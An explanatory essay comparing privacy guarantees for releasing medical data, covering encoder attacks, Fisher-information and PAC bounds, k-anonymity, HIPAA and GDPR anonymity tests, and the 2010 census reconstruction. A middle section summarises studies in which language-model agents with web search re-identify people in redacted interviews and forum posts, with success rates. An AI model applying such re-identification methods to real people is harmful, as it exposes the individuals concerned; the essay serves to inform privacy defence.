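In the paper that broke InstaHide, Carlini and colleagues also proved limits on what any encoder can achieve. Their privacy requirement was weaker than DP. It required only that an attacker be unable to tell which of two X-rays *with the same diagnosis* a hospital had encoded.

Their most general theorem also covers a hospital that processes all its records together and publishes a trained model as the "encoding". Suppose people can use the output to diagnose ordinary X-rays with at least 51% accuracy. Then there are two datasets of n records, differing in one X-ray but in none of the labels, that an attacker can tell apart with probability about 1/2 + 1/(3n).

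The proof uses two conditions, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and four datasets:

1. X-rays labelled "yes" if they show pneumonia.
2. Only X-rays that show both conditions or neither, labelled "yes" for both.
3. Only X-rays that show exactly one condition, labelled "yes" for an enlarged heart.
4. X-rays labelled "yes" if they don't show pneumonia.

A model trained on the encoding of dataset 1 detects pneumonia, and one trained on the encoding of dataset 4 detects its absence. The attacker can nearly always tell these two encodings apart by testing the model on 1,000 X-rays.

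We can change dataset 1 into dataset 4 by way of 2 and 3, replacing one X-ray at a time. Every label is correct for pneumonia from 1 to 2, for an enlarged heart from 2 to 3, and for the absence of pneumonia from 3 to 4. The attacker's test gives opposite results on datasets 1 and 4, which are about 3n replacements apart, so at least one replacement must shift the probability of her result by about 1/(3n).

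For 20,000 patients, this raises the attacker's chance of being right from 50% to only 50.002%. Encryption has to meet a much stricter standard, under which no realistic amount of computing could exploit her advantage. The theorem therefore rules out encodings as secure as encryption, but not DP for a release as a whole, since even ε = 0.0001 allows a larger advantage.

The limits are much tighter if the hospital encodes each X-ray separately and researchers can train accurate models on the encodings to predict many attributes, such as the patient's sex or whether they are over 50. An attacker can then encode some X-rays of her own and train one model per attribute. She runs all the models on a published encoding and compares the predictions with the attributes of an X-ray she suspects is the original. With 100 independent attributes and 90% accuracy, about 90 predictions will match the right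 X-ray, and about 50 will match an unrelated one.

The theorem holds even if the models' mistakes all fall on the same few X-rays. With enough balanced, independent attributes, the attacker's true positive rate exceeds her false positive rate by at least 79 percentage points. Encoded records appealed to hospitals because outsiders could use them for any purpose, but this attack works better as the records serve more purposes.

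The hospital could instead design an encoder for one diagnosis. At the extreme, the encoder could replace each X-ray with the word "pneumonia" or "healthy", which hides everything else. Carlini and colleagues show that any private encoder for a single diagnosis must come close to doing this. Suppose a model diagnoses 60% of encodings correctly, and the hospital encodes one X-ray 101 times with fresh randomness and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If all X-rays with the same diagnosis produce the same mix of encodings, the model is right 60% of the time on each X-ray, and the vote is right about 98% of the time. The encoder and the model together make a nearly perfect diagnostic tool. If the vote fails on some X-rays, their encodings must differ from those of other patients with the same diagnosis, so an attacker can tell them apart.

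So if nobody can diagnose a disease almost perfectly, no encoder for it can be both useful and private in this sense. But the attacker in these proofs starts with the candidate X-rays and only has to match them to their encodings. Carlini and colleagues accept that an encoder might still stop an attacker from reconstructing an X-ray she has never seen.

### What a secret key changes

A secret key makes it easy to hide one X-ray. A hospital could add a secret random number to each pixel, wrapping round from white to black, and the result would be pure noise to anyone without the numbers. But if it used the same numbers for a second X-ray, subtracting one published image from the other would cancel them and expose the difference between the two X-rays. This problem is harder for encoders such as NeuraCrypt, which use one key for thousands of X-rays.

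Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, who designed PEOPL, point out that the theorems don't cover encoders with secret keys. They are right, because an attacker who doesn't know the hospital's weights can't encode her own X-rays to train the attribute models. They also argue that the theorems concern schemes like InstaHide that mix images, but this argument is weaker because the proofs don't restrict how the encoder works.

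In their paper on NeuraCrypt, Carlini and colleagues observe that the same attacks work on keyed encoders if the attacker can get X-rays of her choice encoded. A hospital might allow this unintentionally, because it must encode each new patient's X-ray before a model can diagnose it. An outside company running the model could send people to the hospital as patients, get copies of their X-rays, and match them to the encodings it receives.

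They also examined the ideal encoder behind NeuraCrypt, which secretly swaps each X-ray for a random one with the same diagnosis, and agree that it is perfectly private. Even if an attacker knew the encoding of every X-ray except two that share a diagnosis, each remaining encoding would be equally likely to belong to either X-ray.

But they proved that such an encoder must already contain the rule that researchers hope to learn. With an ideal encoder, a researcher could take one X-ray that shows pneumonia and one that doesn't, and encode each thousands of times with a new key each time. This would turn the two labelled X-rays into a full training set of random X-rays with the right diagnoses. The researcher could train a model on this set, then diagnose each new X-ray by encoding it many times and taking a majority vote of the model's predictions. The diagnoses would be nearly perfect, so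 building the ideal encoder is at least as hard as solving the diagnostic problem. The argument also applies to close approximations of the ideal encoder.

NeuraCrypt's developers replied that nobody had proved neural networks can't be secure encoders, and Carlini and colleagues answered that their theorem proved it. The developers seem to be right on this point, because the proof assumes that an encoded X-ray is still an X-ray with the same diagnosis. That assumption is why a model can learn from images encoded with thousands of different keys. NeuraCrypt produces lists of numbers whose meaning changes with the key, so the proof doesn't apply.

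Esfahanizadeh and colleagues say they aren't seeking perfect privacy. They measure the attacker's average uncertainty about the key, which can be high even when she has a good chance of guessing it. Suppose the attacker is 50% sure of the right key and divides the rest of her belief equally among 2^100 others. Her uncertainty is 51 bits, but her first guess is right half the time.

They also mention schemes in which the encoded data carry no information about any sufficiently small group of records, while outsiders can still learn from the whole. This guarantee does not prevent an attacker who knows enough of the records from learning something about the rest.

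Even perfect encryption would protect the X-rays only from the people training the model. *Order-Revealing Encryption and the Hardness of Private Learning* (2015) describes a way to train a classifier on encrypted examples while revealing only their order. The classifier can still depend heavily on one person's data, which differential privacy would prevent. The paper argues that these two kinds of privacy complement each other but may also conflict.

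### Limiting how well an attacker can rebuild an X-ray

If the hospital can't stop attackers from telling encodings apart, it could still try to stop them from rebuilding the X-rays. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proves a minimum error for any such attempt. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the whole encoder, including its weights, and lacks only the random noise that the hospital adds to each encoding.

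Fisher information measures how strongly the encoding responds to a small change in the record, relative to the noise. If the record is a single number, the Fisher information is the encoder's squared slope divided by the noise variance. For an image with d pixels, it is a d-by-d matrix, JᵀJ/σ², where J contains the slope of every output with respect to every pixel and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

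When the record is a single number x, the bound follows in three steps. Let s be the derivative, with respect to x, of the logarithm of the joint probability density of the record and its encoding.

1. Integrating by parts shows that the attacker's error multiplied by s averages exactly 1, if the density falls to zero at the extremes.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average squared error multiplied by the average of s² is therefore at least 1.
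3. The average of s² is the average Fisher information plus a prior term, which reflects what the attacker knows about such records in advance.

The average squared error is therefore at least 1/(Fisher information + prior term). Adding up over all the pixels gives

average squared error per pixel ≥ d / (Tr(I) + Tr(P))

where I is the average Fisher information matrix, P is the matrix version of the prior term, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

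An older bound leaves out the prior term and holds only for attackers whose guesses are right on average for every record. It does not hold for an attacker who ignores the encoding and always guesses the average X-ray, because her error stays the same however much noise the hospital adds.

Hwang and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with (1/d) · Tr((I + P)⁻¹), which is never smaller and often much larger. Suppose a record has two numbers, and the encoder multiplies the first by 10, leaves the second alone, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both. The Fisher information matrix has eigenvalues of 100 and 1. If the attacker has no prior knowledge, the two bounds are

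old bound: 2/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.02

new bound: ½ · (1/100 + 1/1) = 0.505

The new bound is exact here. The attacker can estimate the first number with a squared error of 0.01 and the second with 1, for an average of 0.505. The old bound adds up the information about both numbers before inverting it, as if knowing more about one could make up for knowing little about the other.

The better bound doesn't make the encoder any safer, though. The attacker still knows the first number to within about 0.1, and an average of 0.505 offers little reassurance if that number is the size of a tumour.

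Hwang and colleagues also give a bound for encoders without noise, but it is above zero only if the encoder consistently discards part of the image. NeuraCrypt scrambles the image rather than discarding parts of it, so its bound is probably zero. To get larger bounds, Hwang and colleagues sometimes treat very faint signals as discarded. These larger bounds are estimates, because without noise an attacker could in principle amplify those signals.

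For real images, the prior term is also an estimate. Maeng and colleagues had to add noise to their test photographs to make the estimate stable, and when they added very little, an attack beat their calculated bound. Hwang and colleagues took the prior from an existing image generator, and their bounds held in all their tests on handwritten digits and small photographs.

Fisher information is attractive mainly because it requires less noise than DP. Maeng and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10's small photographs by converting a DP guarantee into a minimum reconstruction error. The errors in the table apply only to attackers whose guesses are right on average.

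| Guaranteed squared error per pixel | Accuracy with Fisher information | Accuracy with DP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 93.1% | 64.6% |
| 0.0001 | 93.1% | 56.7% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 46.5% |
| 0.01 | 87.5% | 33.0% |

But a squared error of 0.01 means a typical pixel is off by a tenth of the range from black to white, so even the last row could allow a recognisable picture. DP also limits other attacks, such as guessing a diagnosis, which this comparison leaves out.

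They also trained models on encoded photographs, which is closer to what the hospital wants outsiders to do. Accuracy was 82% when they trained the encoder on other CIFAR-10 photographs and 75% when they used a different collection, compared with 93% for ordinary training. When they made the guaranteed error ten times as large, accuracy fell to 79% and 43%. The hospital would therefore do best with an encoder trained on similar X-rays, which it would have to get elsewhere or set aside from its own.

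### Average errors and unusual patients

These bounds also average over patients. Suppose an attacker could perfectly rebuild the X-rays of all 200 patients with the rare disease, and the average squared error for everyone else was 0.510. The average for all 20,000 patients would still be 0.505.

Maeng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain why they have no worst-case version. An attacker who always answers with one particular patient's X-ray has zero error on that patient without looking at any encoding, so the minimum error for any given patient is zero. They suggest calculating the Fisher information for each record to find those most at risk. DP avoids the difficulty by comparing the attacker's success with and without the patient's record. This attacker does equally well either way, so she has learned nothing from the release.

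Pixel error can also be a poor measure of harm. Hwang and colleagues point out that an attacker can get a fairly low error on handwritten digits by drawing white squiggles on a black background, without knowing which digit the image shows. They extended their bounds to LPIPS, a measure closer to how people judge similarity, but the LPIPS bounds were looser. Squared error is easiest to interpret when the record is a single quantity, such as a patient's weight.

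### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (2022) proposes a more general guarantee, based on how hard it is for an adversary to recover the secret. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The guarantees of modern encryption and DP are based instead on whether an adversary can tell two inputs apart, an approach that *PAC Privacy and Black-Box Privatization* (Xiao and Devadas, 2025) traces to 1982 work on encryption.

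The publisher first states a distribution that the data come from and decides what counts as a successful attack, such as guessing a diagnosis or rebuilding most of an image. The publisher then simulates many datasets from that distribution, runs the procedure on each, measures how much the output varies, and adds more noise the more it varies.

This works even for a procedure that nobody can analyse mathematically. DP, by contrast, needs a limit on how much one record can change the output. Hwang and colleagues note that calculating that limit exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. The publisher can clip the outputs to impose a limit, but may then have to add far more noise than typical records need.

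Suppose the output is one number with variance v, and the hospital adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². The release then carries at most ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits of information about the data, or half a bit if the two variances are equal. With half a bit, an attacker whose blind guesses would be right 1% of the time can be right at most about 17% of the time.

The noise can also stay small when a release contains many values. A worst-case guarantee can require noise that grows with the square root of the number of values, which is a factor of 224 for a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray. *PAC Privacy* shows that the noise needn't grow for many practical tasks.

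This can leave an unusual patient badly exposed. Suppose an encoder gives 0 for almost everyone but 100 for the one patient in 10,000 who has a rare implant. The variance is about 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 meets the half-bit limit. The hospital would expect two such patients among its 20,000, and anyone could spot them, because their encodings would be near 100 while everyone else's were near 0. Yet an attacker's average accuracy would barely change, because always guessing "no implant" is already right 99.99% of the time, and the encodings raise that only to 100%. Under DP with ε = 1, Laplace noise would need a standard deviation of about 141, which would hide the implant but also nearly all the other information in the encoding.

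The guarantee also depends on the stated distribution of the records. The hospital knows this distribution if it picks the records at random from a larger collection of its own. Otherwise it has to estimate the distribution of X-rays in general. The distribution is different for an attacker who already knows most of the records, so the hospital's calculation may not cover her. Hwang and colleagues add that nobody has tested the PAC bound for encoders against realistic attacks.

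### When learnable encryption is possible

In *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024) asked whether encoded records can be useful for training while hiding both the records and the secret encoder. They showed that no such encoding can match the worst-case security of encryption. This largely rules out the exception that Esfahanizadeh and colleagues had found for secret keys, at least for anyone who wants security that strong.

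A simple example shows why a secret key doesn't help. Suppose an attacker chooses two collections of X-rays with the same list of labels, which are the true diagnoses in one collection and random in the other. The hospital encodes one collection with a secret key and publishes the encodings with the labels. The attacker trains a model on half the encodings and tests it on the other half. If the model predicts those labels well, they were the true diagnoses. Proper encryption would have hidden which collection was published, but an encoding that hid this would be useless for training.

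The leak in this example is harmless, since the hospital wants everyone to know that its labels are real diagnoses. An encoder can therefore fail to match encryption without putting patients at risk, but the hospital then needs some other guarantee.

Xiao and colleagues start with scrambling methods that had no privacy proof, such as multiplying records by a secret matrix, mixing records together and shuffling them. They then add noise and use PAC privacy to calculate how much the result leaks. They report a much better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than existing methods of calculation give, for both reconstruction and membership inference. The scrambling can therefore contribute to a provable guarantee, as long as the hospital accepts one that depends on an assumed distribution and holds on average.

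### Comparing the guarantees

| | What it limits | What it assumes | Several releases | Unusual patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP for each record | How well anyone can tell two records apart | Nothing about the data or the attacker's knowledge | Epsilons add | Same limit as for everyone |
| Secret random encoder | Nothing proven for real networks | The attacker has no key and no matching X-rays | No proven rule | No guarantee |
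| Fisher information | Average error in rebuilding a record | A smooth encoder with noise, and an estimate of what records look like | Information adds, which lowers the minimum error | Included only in the average |
| PAC privacy | Average success of a chosen attack | Data from a stated distribution | Limits on information add | Included only in the average |

For example, if the hospital publishes each two-number record twice with fresh noise, the Fisher information doubles and the guaranteed error halves from 0.505 to about 0.25. The hospital can calculate this loss of protection, but InstaHide's developers could not do so when they published dozens of encodings of each image.

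Releases by other people are a harder problem. If another clinic later publishes scans of some of the same patients, attackers will know more about those patients than the hospital assumed, so the hospital's Fisher or PAC calculation may understate the risk. DP still limits how far the hospital's own release can shift an attacker's odds, because that limit doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.

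## Removing identifiers, and what privacy law accepts as anonymous

An encoder is meant to make real X-rays unreadable. More often, publishers leave the records readable and remove names, addresses and other identifiers. Researchers then get sharp images and true diagnoses, which they can't get from DP or synthetic data.

Even after names are removed, other details, called quasi-identifiers, can still identify someone in combination, as Governor Weld's date of birth, sex and zip code did. Cohen (2022) notes in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* that 44% of people in the 2010 US census were the only person of their age and sex in their census block.

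### Hiding each patient in a group

The best-known remedy is k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 others. Publishers usually achieve this by making the values less precise, for example by replacing ages with ranges. In the table below, k is 2. The hospital would publish only the last three columns.

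| Real age and zip code | Published age | Published zip code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 02138 | 30–39 | starts 0213 | Pneumonia |
| 37, 02139 | 30–39 | starts 0213 | Pneumonia |
| 52, 02141 | 50–59 | starts 0214 | Healthy |
| 55, 02142 | 50–59 | starts 0214 | Tumour |
| 58, 02141 | 50–59 | starts 0214 | Pneumonia |

Suppose a neighbour knows that the 34-year-old had an X-ray at this hospital. He can't tell which of the first two rows is hers, but both list pneumonia, so he learns her diagnosis. A refinement called ℓ-diversity prevents this by requiring several different diagnoses in each group.

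The last three rows already have different diagnoses, but someone with outside knowledge can still narrow them down. An employer who saw the 55-year-old take six months off after her X-ray can rule out "healthy" and probably pneumonia, which seldom keeps anyone away for that long. If another clinic had also treated her and published its own k-anonymous table, an attacker could look for the one diagnosis that appears in her group in both tables. k-anonymity has no composition rule to limit what two releases reveal together.

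A publisher could treat every column as a quasi-identifier, including the diagnosis. Cohen shows that this can also fail if the software coarsens the data no more than necessary. For example, if the software hides the sex of two otherwise identical patients, one must be a man and the other a woman, because otherwise there would have been no need to hide it. Cohen proves that attackers can use such clues to recover hidden details without any outside knowledge. But Cohen knew of no free software package that guarantees minimal coarsening, and didn't test the attack on any.

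Cohen also attacked a real dataset, the records of students on Harvard and MIT's online learning platform, EdX. The universities had published it with k = 5, after statistical experts prepared it to comply with US student privacy law. Cohen used LinkedIn to identify three students and found thousands more who were potentially vulnerable. Even three identifications counter the argument, made by supporters of k-anonymity, that nobody had broken a dataset that experts had prepared under strict rules.

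The method doesn't protect the X-rays themselves. Every X-ray is different, and blurring five of them until they matched would remove the detail researchers need. If the X-rays are published unblurred, anyone with a copy of a patient's X-ray could find it in the collection and read the diagnosis next to it.

### Redacting text

Identifiers can appear anywhere in doctors' notes, so software has to find them before it can remove them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes a model that was trained on one collection of notes and found only 39% of the names in another, where dictionary-based tools found 97%. A single missed mention can be enough to identify someone. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) points out that masking three of a name's four mentions leaves the risk unchanged.

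Even perfect redaction of identifiers leaves the rest of the text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that text reveals, using patient profiles from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions. The attacker knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record, and used them to search for the matching profile. After Microsoft's commercial redaction tool removed the identifiers, the attacker could still infer 74% of the original information.

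That figure is high partly because redaction is supposed to keep the medical facts. Someone who knows a few of those facts can use them to find the record and read the rest.

Xin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write synthetic profiles. Without DP, the attacker could infer 48% of the information. DP gave the strongest protection of all the methods, but a model answered the exam questions less accurately with the DP profiles than with no profile. GPT-2 is an old model, so a newer generator might do better.

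### Re-identification by language models

Matching a redacted text to a person used to require an acquaintance or a patient investigator. Several 2026 studies show that language models with web search can now do it cheaply.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Twenty-four mentioned published work, and Li linked six of those to specific publications. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

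Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for interviews with the general workforce included a promise that nothing participants said would be "personally attributed" to them. Consent may have allowed Anthropic to publish the interviews, but it doesn't make them anonymous.

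In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) attacked some of the same interviews and several collections of forum posts. In the table, precision is the share of the attacker's answers that were right.

| Task | People | Correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the scientist in a redacted interview | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Name the author of redacted Hacker News posts | 338 | 67% | 90% |
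| Find a LinkedIn user's account among 89,000 on Hacker News | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | about a third | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's film comments across different forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

On the LinkedIn task, an older method without language models found only 0.1%. People who wrote more were much easier to identify. In the film forums, at 90% precision, the attack matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

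These rates probably overstate the risk to people who try to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers then removed the links. Nobody has a list of the correct matches for the interviews, so the researchers had to judge their matches themselves.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that they found again when they repeated the search. To test identification where the answers were known, they also generated 822 fictional interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The five best model set-ups each identified the person behind 47% to 48% of these interviews. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

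Success depended heavily on occupation. Counting only confident answers, the models identified an average of 51% of professors but 6% of actors. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, confident answers were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could ignore the less confident ones.

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. The table gives the average for 12 model set-ups and the result for Kimi K3, a strong model with downloadable weights.

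| Further protection | Average identified | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62% | 85% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% | 65% |
| Removing passages that a model trained on past attacks had flagged | 35% | 55% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34% | 57% |

Masking did little because ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a date, still identified people. False details worked better, but they make the text less useful for research, and some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the average to 22%, but a real attacker wouldn't give that instruction.

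Most patients have less information about them online than professors do, so a hospital's notes would probably be harder to match. But some notes describe a car crash that made the local news, or an illness the patient has written about on a forum.

A language model that searches a DP release is only post-processing it, so the guarantee still holds. Lermen and colleagues therefore seem mistaken when they suggest that DP doesn't account for such attacks because its designers had structured databases in mind. The difficulty is producing useful text with DP.

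### Two routes under US law

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital publish records without patients' permission once it has de-identified them in one of two ways.

Under the Safe Harbor route, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, full-face photographs and medical record numbers. It may keep only the year of a date and, in most cases, the first three digits of a zip code. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. These rules would have stopped Sweeney's search for Weld.

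The list is easy to follow, but it doesn't measure how identifiable the remaining details are. It ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, which could cover a patient's unusual job. Software that searches for names and dates would probably miss the job.

Under the Expert Determination route, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must determine and document that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers who is expected to receive the data and what other information they could reasonably get. This route lets the hospital keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, but two experts could disagree about what counts as very small. An expert could rely on DP, though HIPAA doesn't mention it.

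### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. Data is anonymous if nobody can identify the people in it by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on this test in July 2026. The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), requires the chance of identification to be insignificant in practice, but not necessarily zero.

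Whether data counts as anonymous depends on the cost and time needed to identify someone, the available technology and what else an attacker could find out. A publisher can't assume that nobody will be motivated to try identifying people. Depending on the release, it may have to consider journalists, relatives, rogue employees and criminals. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, so data that is anonymous now may later become personal data again. If even one person in a dataset is identifiable, the publisher must generally treat the whole dataset as personal.

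Whether data counts as anonymous can also depend on who holds it, as the EU Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* in 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. The court accepted that such data can be personal for the sender but anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the SRB still had to inform the shareholders and creditors of who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them.

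A hospital in the same position would have to tell its patients about the recipients of their data, even if the data were anonymous to those recipients. Public release is harder to justify than sending data to one recipient, because anyone might hold the information needed to identify the patients.

The EDPB applied the test to trained models in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract that data from it, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to judge each model separately. The opinion mentions DP as one training method that can help, but doesn't require it or set an ε.

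The 2026 draft has three criteria for any kind of data:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect a record to other information about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect them, beyond what general knowledge would show.

Data that meets all three tests is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. In the five-row table, the records of the three older patients fail the isolation test because each has a different diagnosis. The records of the two younger patients pass that test but fail the inference test because both patients had pneumonia, so anyone who knows that either one is in the table learns that patient's diagnosis.

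For inferences that are hard to trace, the EDPB suggests making the release twice, once with the person's records and once without. If an attacker can draw the inference only from the version that includes those records, the release has revealed something about that person. This test is very close to the comparison that defines differential privacy, and both treat the smoker's insurance premium the same way. Differential privacy would therefore be good evidence that a release meets the third criterion, but only if ε is small for each person.

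The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines are still a draft, with comments due by 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). They don't specify when to use k-anonymity or DP, as digidata notes in *Anonymisation After SRB*. The GDPR itself doesn't mention or require DP.

### Singling out

The GDPR gives "singling out" as one way to identify a person, but doesn't define it. Cohen and Nissim (2019) propose a mathematical definition in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*. An attacker studies the release and writes a description, and she isolates someone if it fits exactly one record in the original data.

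She can sometimes do this by luck. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with probability

365 · (1/365) · (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

A description that fits a fraction w of the population isolates someone among n people with probability n·w·(1 − w)^(n−1). For 20,000 patients and a description that fits one person in a billion, the probability is 0.002%. A release fails Cohen and Nissim's test if it lets an attacker use a description that fits so few people to isolate someone much more often than would happen by chance.

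k-anonymity can fail badly. Suppose a table with k = 5 has many columns, and the values shared by one group of five patients are so specific that they fit only one person in a billion. The attacker adds a condition that about one person in five meets, such as a birthday between 1 January and 14 March. The full description fits exactly one of the five with probability 5 · (1/5) · (4/5)^4, or about 41%.

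Cohen and Nissim prove that DP passes this test, and the argument for pure DP is short. If the hospital had swapped one patient's record for a stranger's before making the release, the attacker's description could fit that patient only by luck, with probability at most w. Using the real record can multiply this probability by at most e^ε, so the chance of isolating any of the n patients is at most n·e^ε·w. With the same numbers as before, that is 0.005% at ε = 1 and 6% at ε = 8, so passing guarantees much less protection when ε is large.

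These results contradict EU guidance from 2014, which said that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that DP "may not". Cohen and Nissim urged regulators to reconsider. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the new guidelines will replace the 2014 guidance once finalised. But the draft's isolation test checks for unique records in the published data, whereas Cohen and Nissim's checks for them in the original data. A k-anonymous table in which every column is a quasi-identifier would pass the EDPB's test but could still fail Cohen and Nissim's.

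Cohen and Nissim consider their test necessary for anonymity but not sufficient. It assumes randomly sampled data and an attacker with no outside knowledge of the dataset. Releasing one exact count passes the test, but releasing a modest number of them together can single someone out.

### Contracts and controlled access

Supporters of removing identifiers argue that the law requires reasonable protection, not the level of security that encryption provides. They trust experts to judge what outsiders could know, and they have dismissed published attacks as the work of highly skilled academics. That last argument is much weaker now that an attempt at re-identification can cost 50 cents.

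The case for removing identifiers is stronger when the publisher also controls who sees the data. A hospital could remove the identifiers from its X-rays, keep the images on its own server, and let approved researchers work on them there without downloading anything. Researchers would sign a contract not to identify anyone, and the hospital could log what they did. A stranger with an old copy of someone's X-ray would then be unable to compare it with the hospital's images.

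HIPAA has a similar arrangement, the limited data set, which can include full dates and zip codes if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact patients. In the EU, the EDPB gives less weight to contracts. It doesn't treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. A contract can therefore only supplement technical measures.

In one of the EDPB's examples, those measures help protect a research institute's table of patients' sex, year of birth, partial postcode and diagnosis. The institute has strong security and prevents staff from making copies. Relatives who know that a patient is in the table could identify that patient's record, but the institute concludes that they are very unlikely to see the data, even after a leak.

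Controlled access limits who can attack the data but not what a successful attacker learns. If someone stole the X-rays, removing the names would protect patients only from people who had no other data to match with the images. Controlled access also excludes many researchers, since somebody has to approve each one and pay for the server.

Even so, it is the most practical way to let outsiders study 20,000 sharp X-rays, including those of the 200 patients with the rare disease. The hospital would still have to check the models and tables of results that researchers take away, and could require DP for them.

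## Publishing statistics: the US census and the ban on added noise

A hospital reveals far less by publishing only tables of counts than by sharing its X-rays. The US Census Bureau has published such tables for decades, under a law that forbids it to reveal any individual person's or business's answers. Its use of differential privacy for the 2020 census was the method's largest public test. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method along with several older ones.

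### Rebuilding the 2010 census

For the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. It picked some households, especially ones that stood out, and exchanged their records with those of similar households nearby. The two households in each swap had the same number of people, so swapping didn't change the population of any block, the smallest census area. After the 2010 census, the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person.

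Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that many accurate answers about a dataset should let an attacker rebuild it. According to Abowd, Sexton and colleagues, the Census Bureau announced a research programme on this risk in 2016. The Bureau treated each published count as an equation that the hidden records had to satisfy, and used software to search for a list of people that fitted about six billion of these equations. This produced a record for every resident, with their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

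These records exactly matched the confidential ones for 46% of the population. By linking them with commercial databases, the Bureau attached names to about 138 million records. It correctly re-identified more than 52 million people, as The Markup reported, but only 38% of the names were right, and an outsider couldn't have told which.

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the experiment had no control group. In a block of 100 people, an invented "man aged 34" would match somebody with probability 1 − (159/160)^100, or 47%, if 80 ages and two sexes were all equally common. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated random ages and sexes and found a match 53% of the time. When they also guessed the most common race and ethnicity in each block, they expected complete matches for 41% of people,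 close to the Bureau's 46%.

Abowd and other Bureau researchers replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They used the age ranges published for blocks instead of exact ages and calculated that at least 79.9% of the rebuilt records were right in every detail. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of residents fitted the tables, so an attacker could know without seeing any confidential data that the list was right, apart from any changes made by swapping.

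They also looked at people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one in their block. Ruggles and Van Riper's way of guessing is always wrong about these people. For 3.4 million of them, an attacker who knew their address, age and sex could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

The critics were right that the 46% figure is a poor measure of the risk, but the reply shows that an attacker could learn much more from the tables than by guessing. Many people wouldn't consider their race a secret from someone who already knows where they live. The law protects the answer anyway, and the same attack would be more harmful if the census asked about something more sensitive.

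### Adding noise and making the numbers add up

The system that the Bureau built for 2020, the TopDown Algorithm, works as follows:

1. Count each kind of person in every area at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks.
2. Add whole-number Gaussian noise to the counts.
3. Find the national counts that best fit the noisy ones, with none below zero.
4. Do the same for the states, making them add up to the national counts, and continue down to the blocks.
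5. Turn the final counts into one artificial record per person, and produce the published tables from those records.

Suppose three neighbouring blocks have 60, 40 and 0 residents. Their noisy counts are 57, 44 and −4, and the system has already set their total at 101. The closest non-negative counts that add up to 101 are 57, 44 and 0.

Raising −4 to 0 removes an impossible result but introduces a bias. Over thousands of empty blocks, positive and negative noise would cancel out, but raising the negative counts to zero leaves only the positive noise, so empty blocks gain residents on average. The totals are fixed, so these residents must come from fuller blocks. In the same way, the smallest racial groups in an area tend to gain people from the largest ones.

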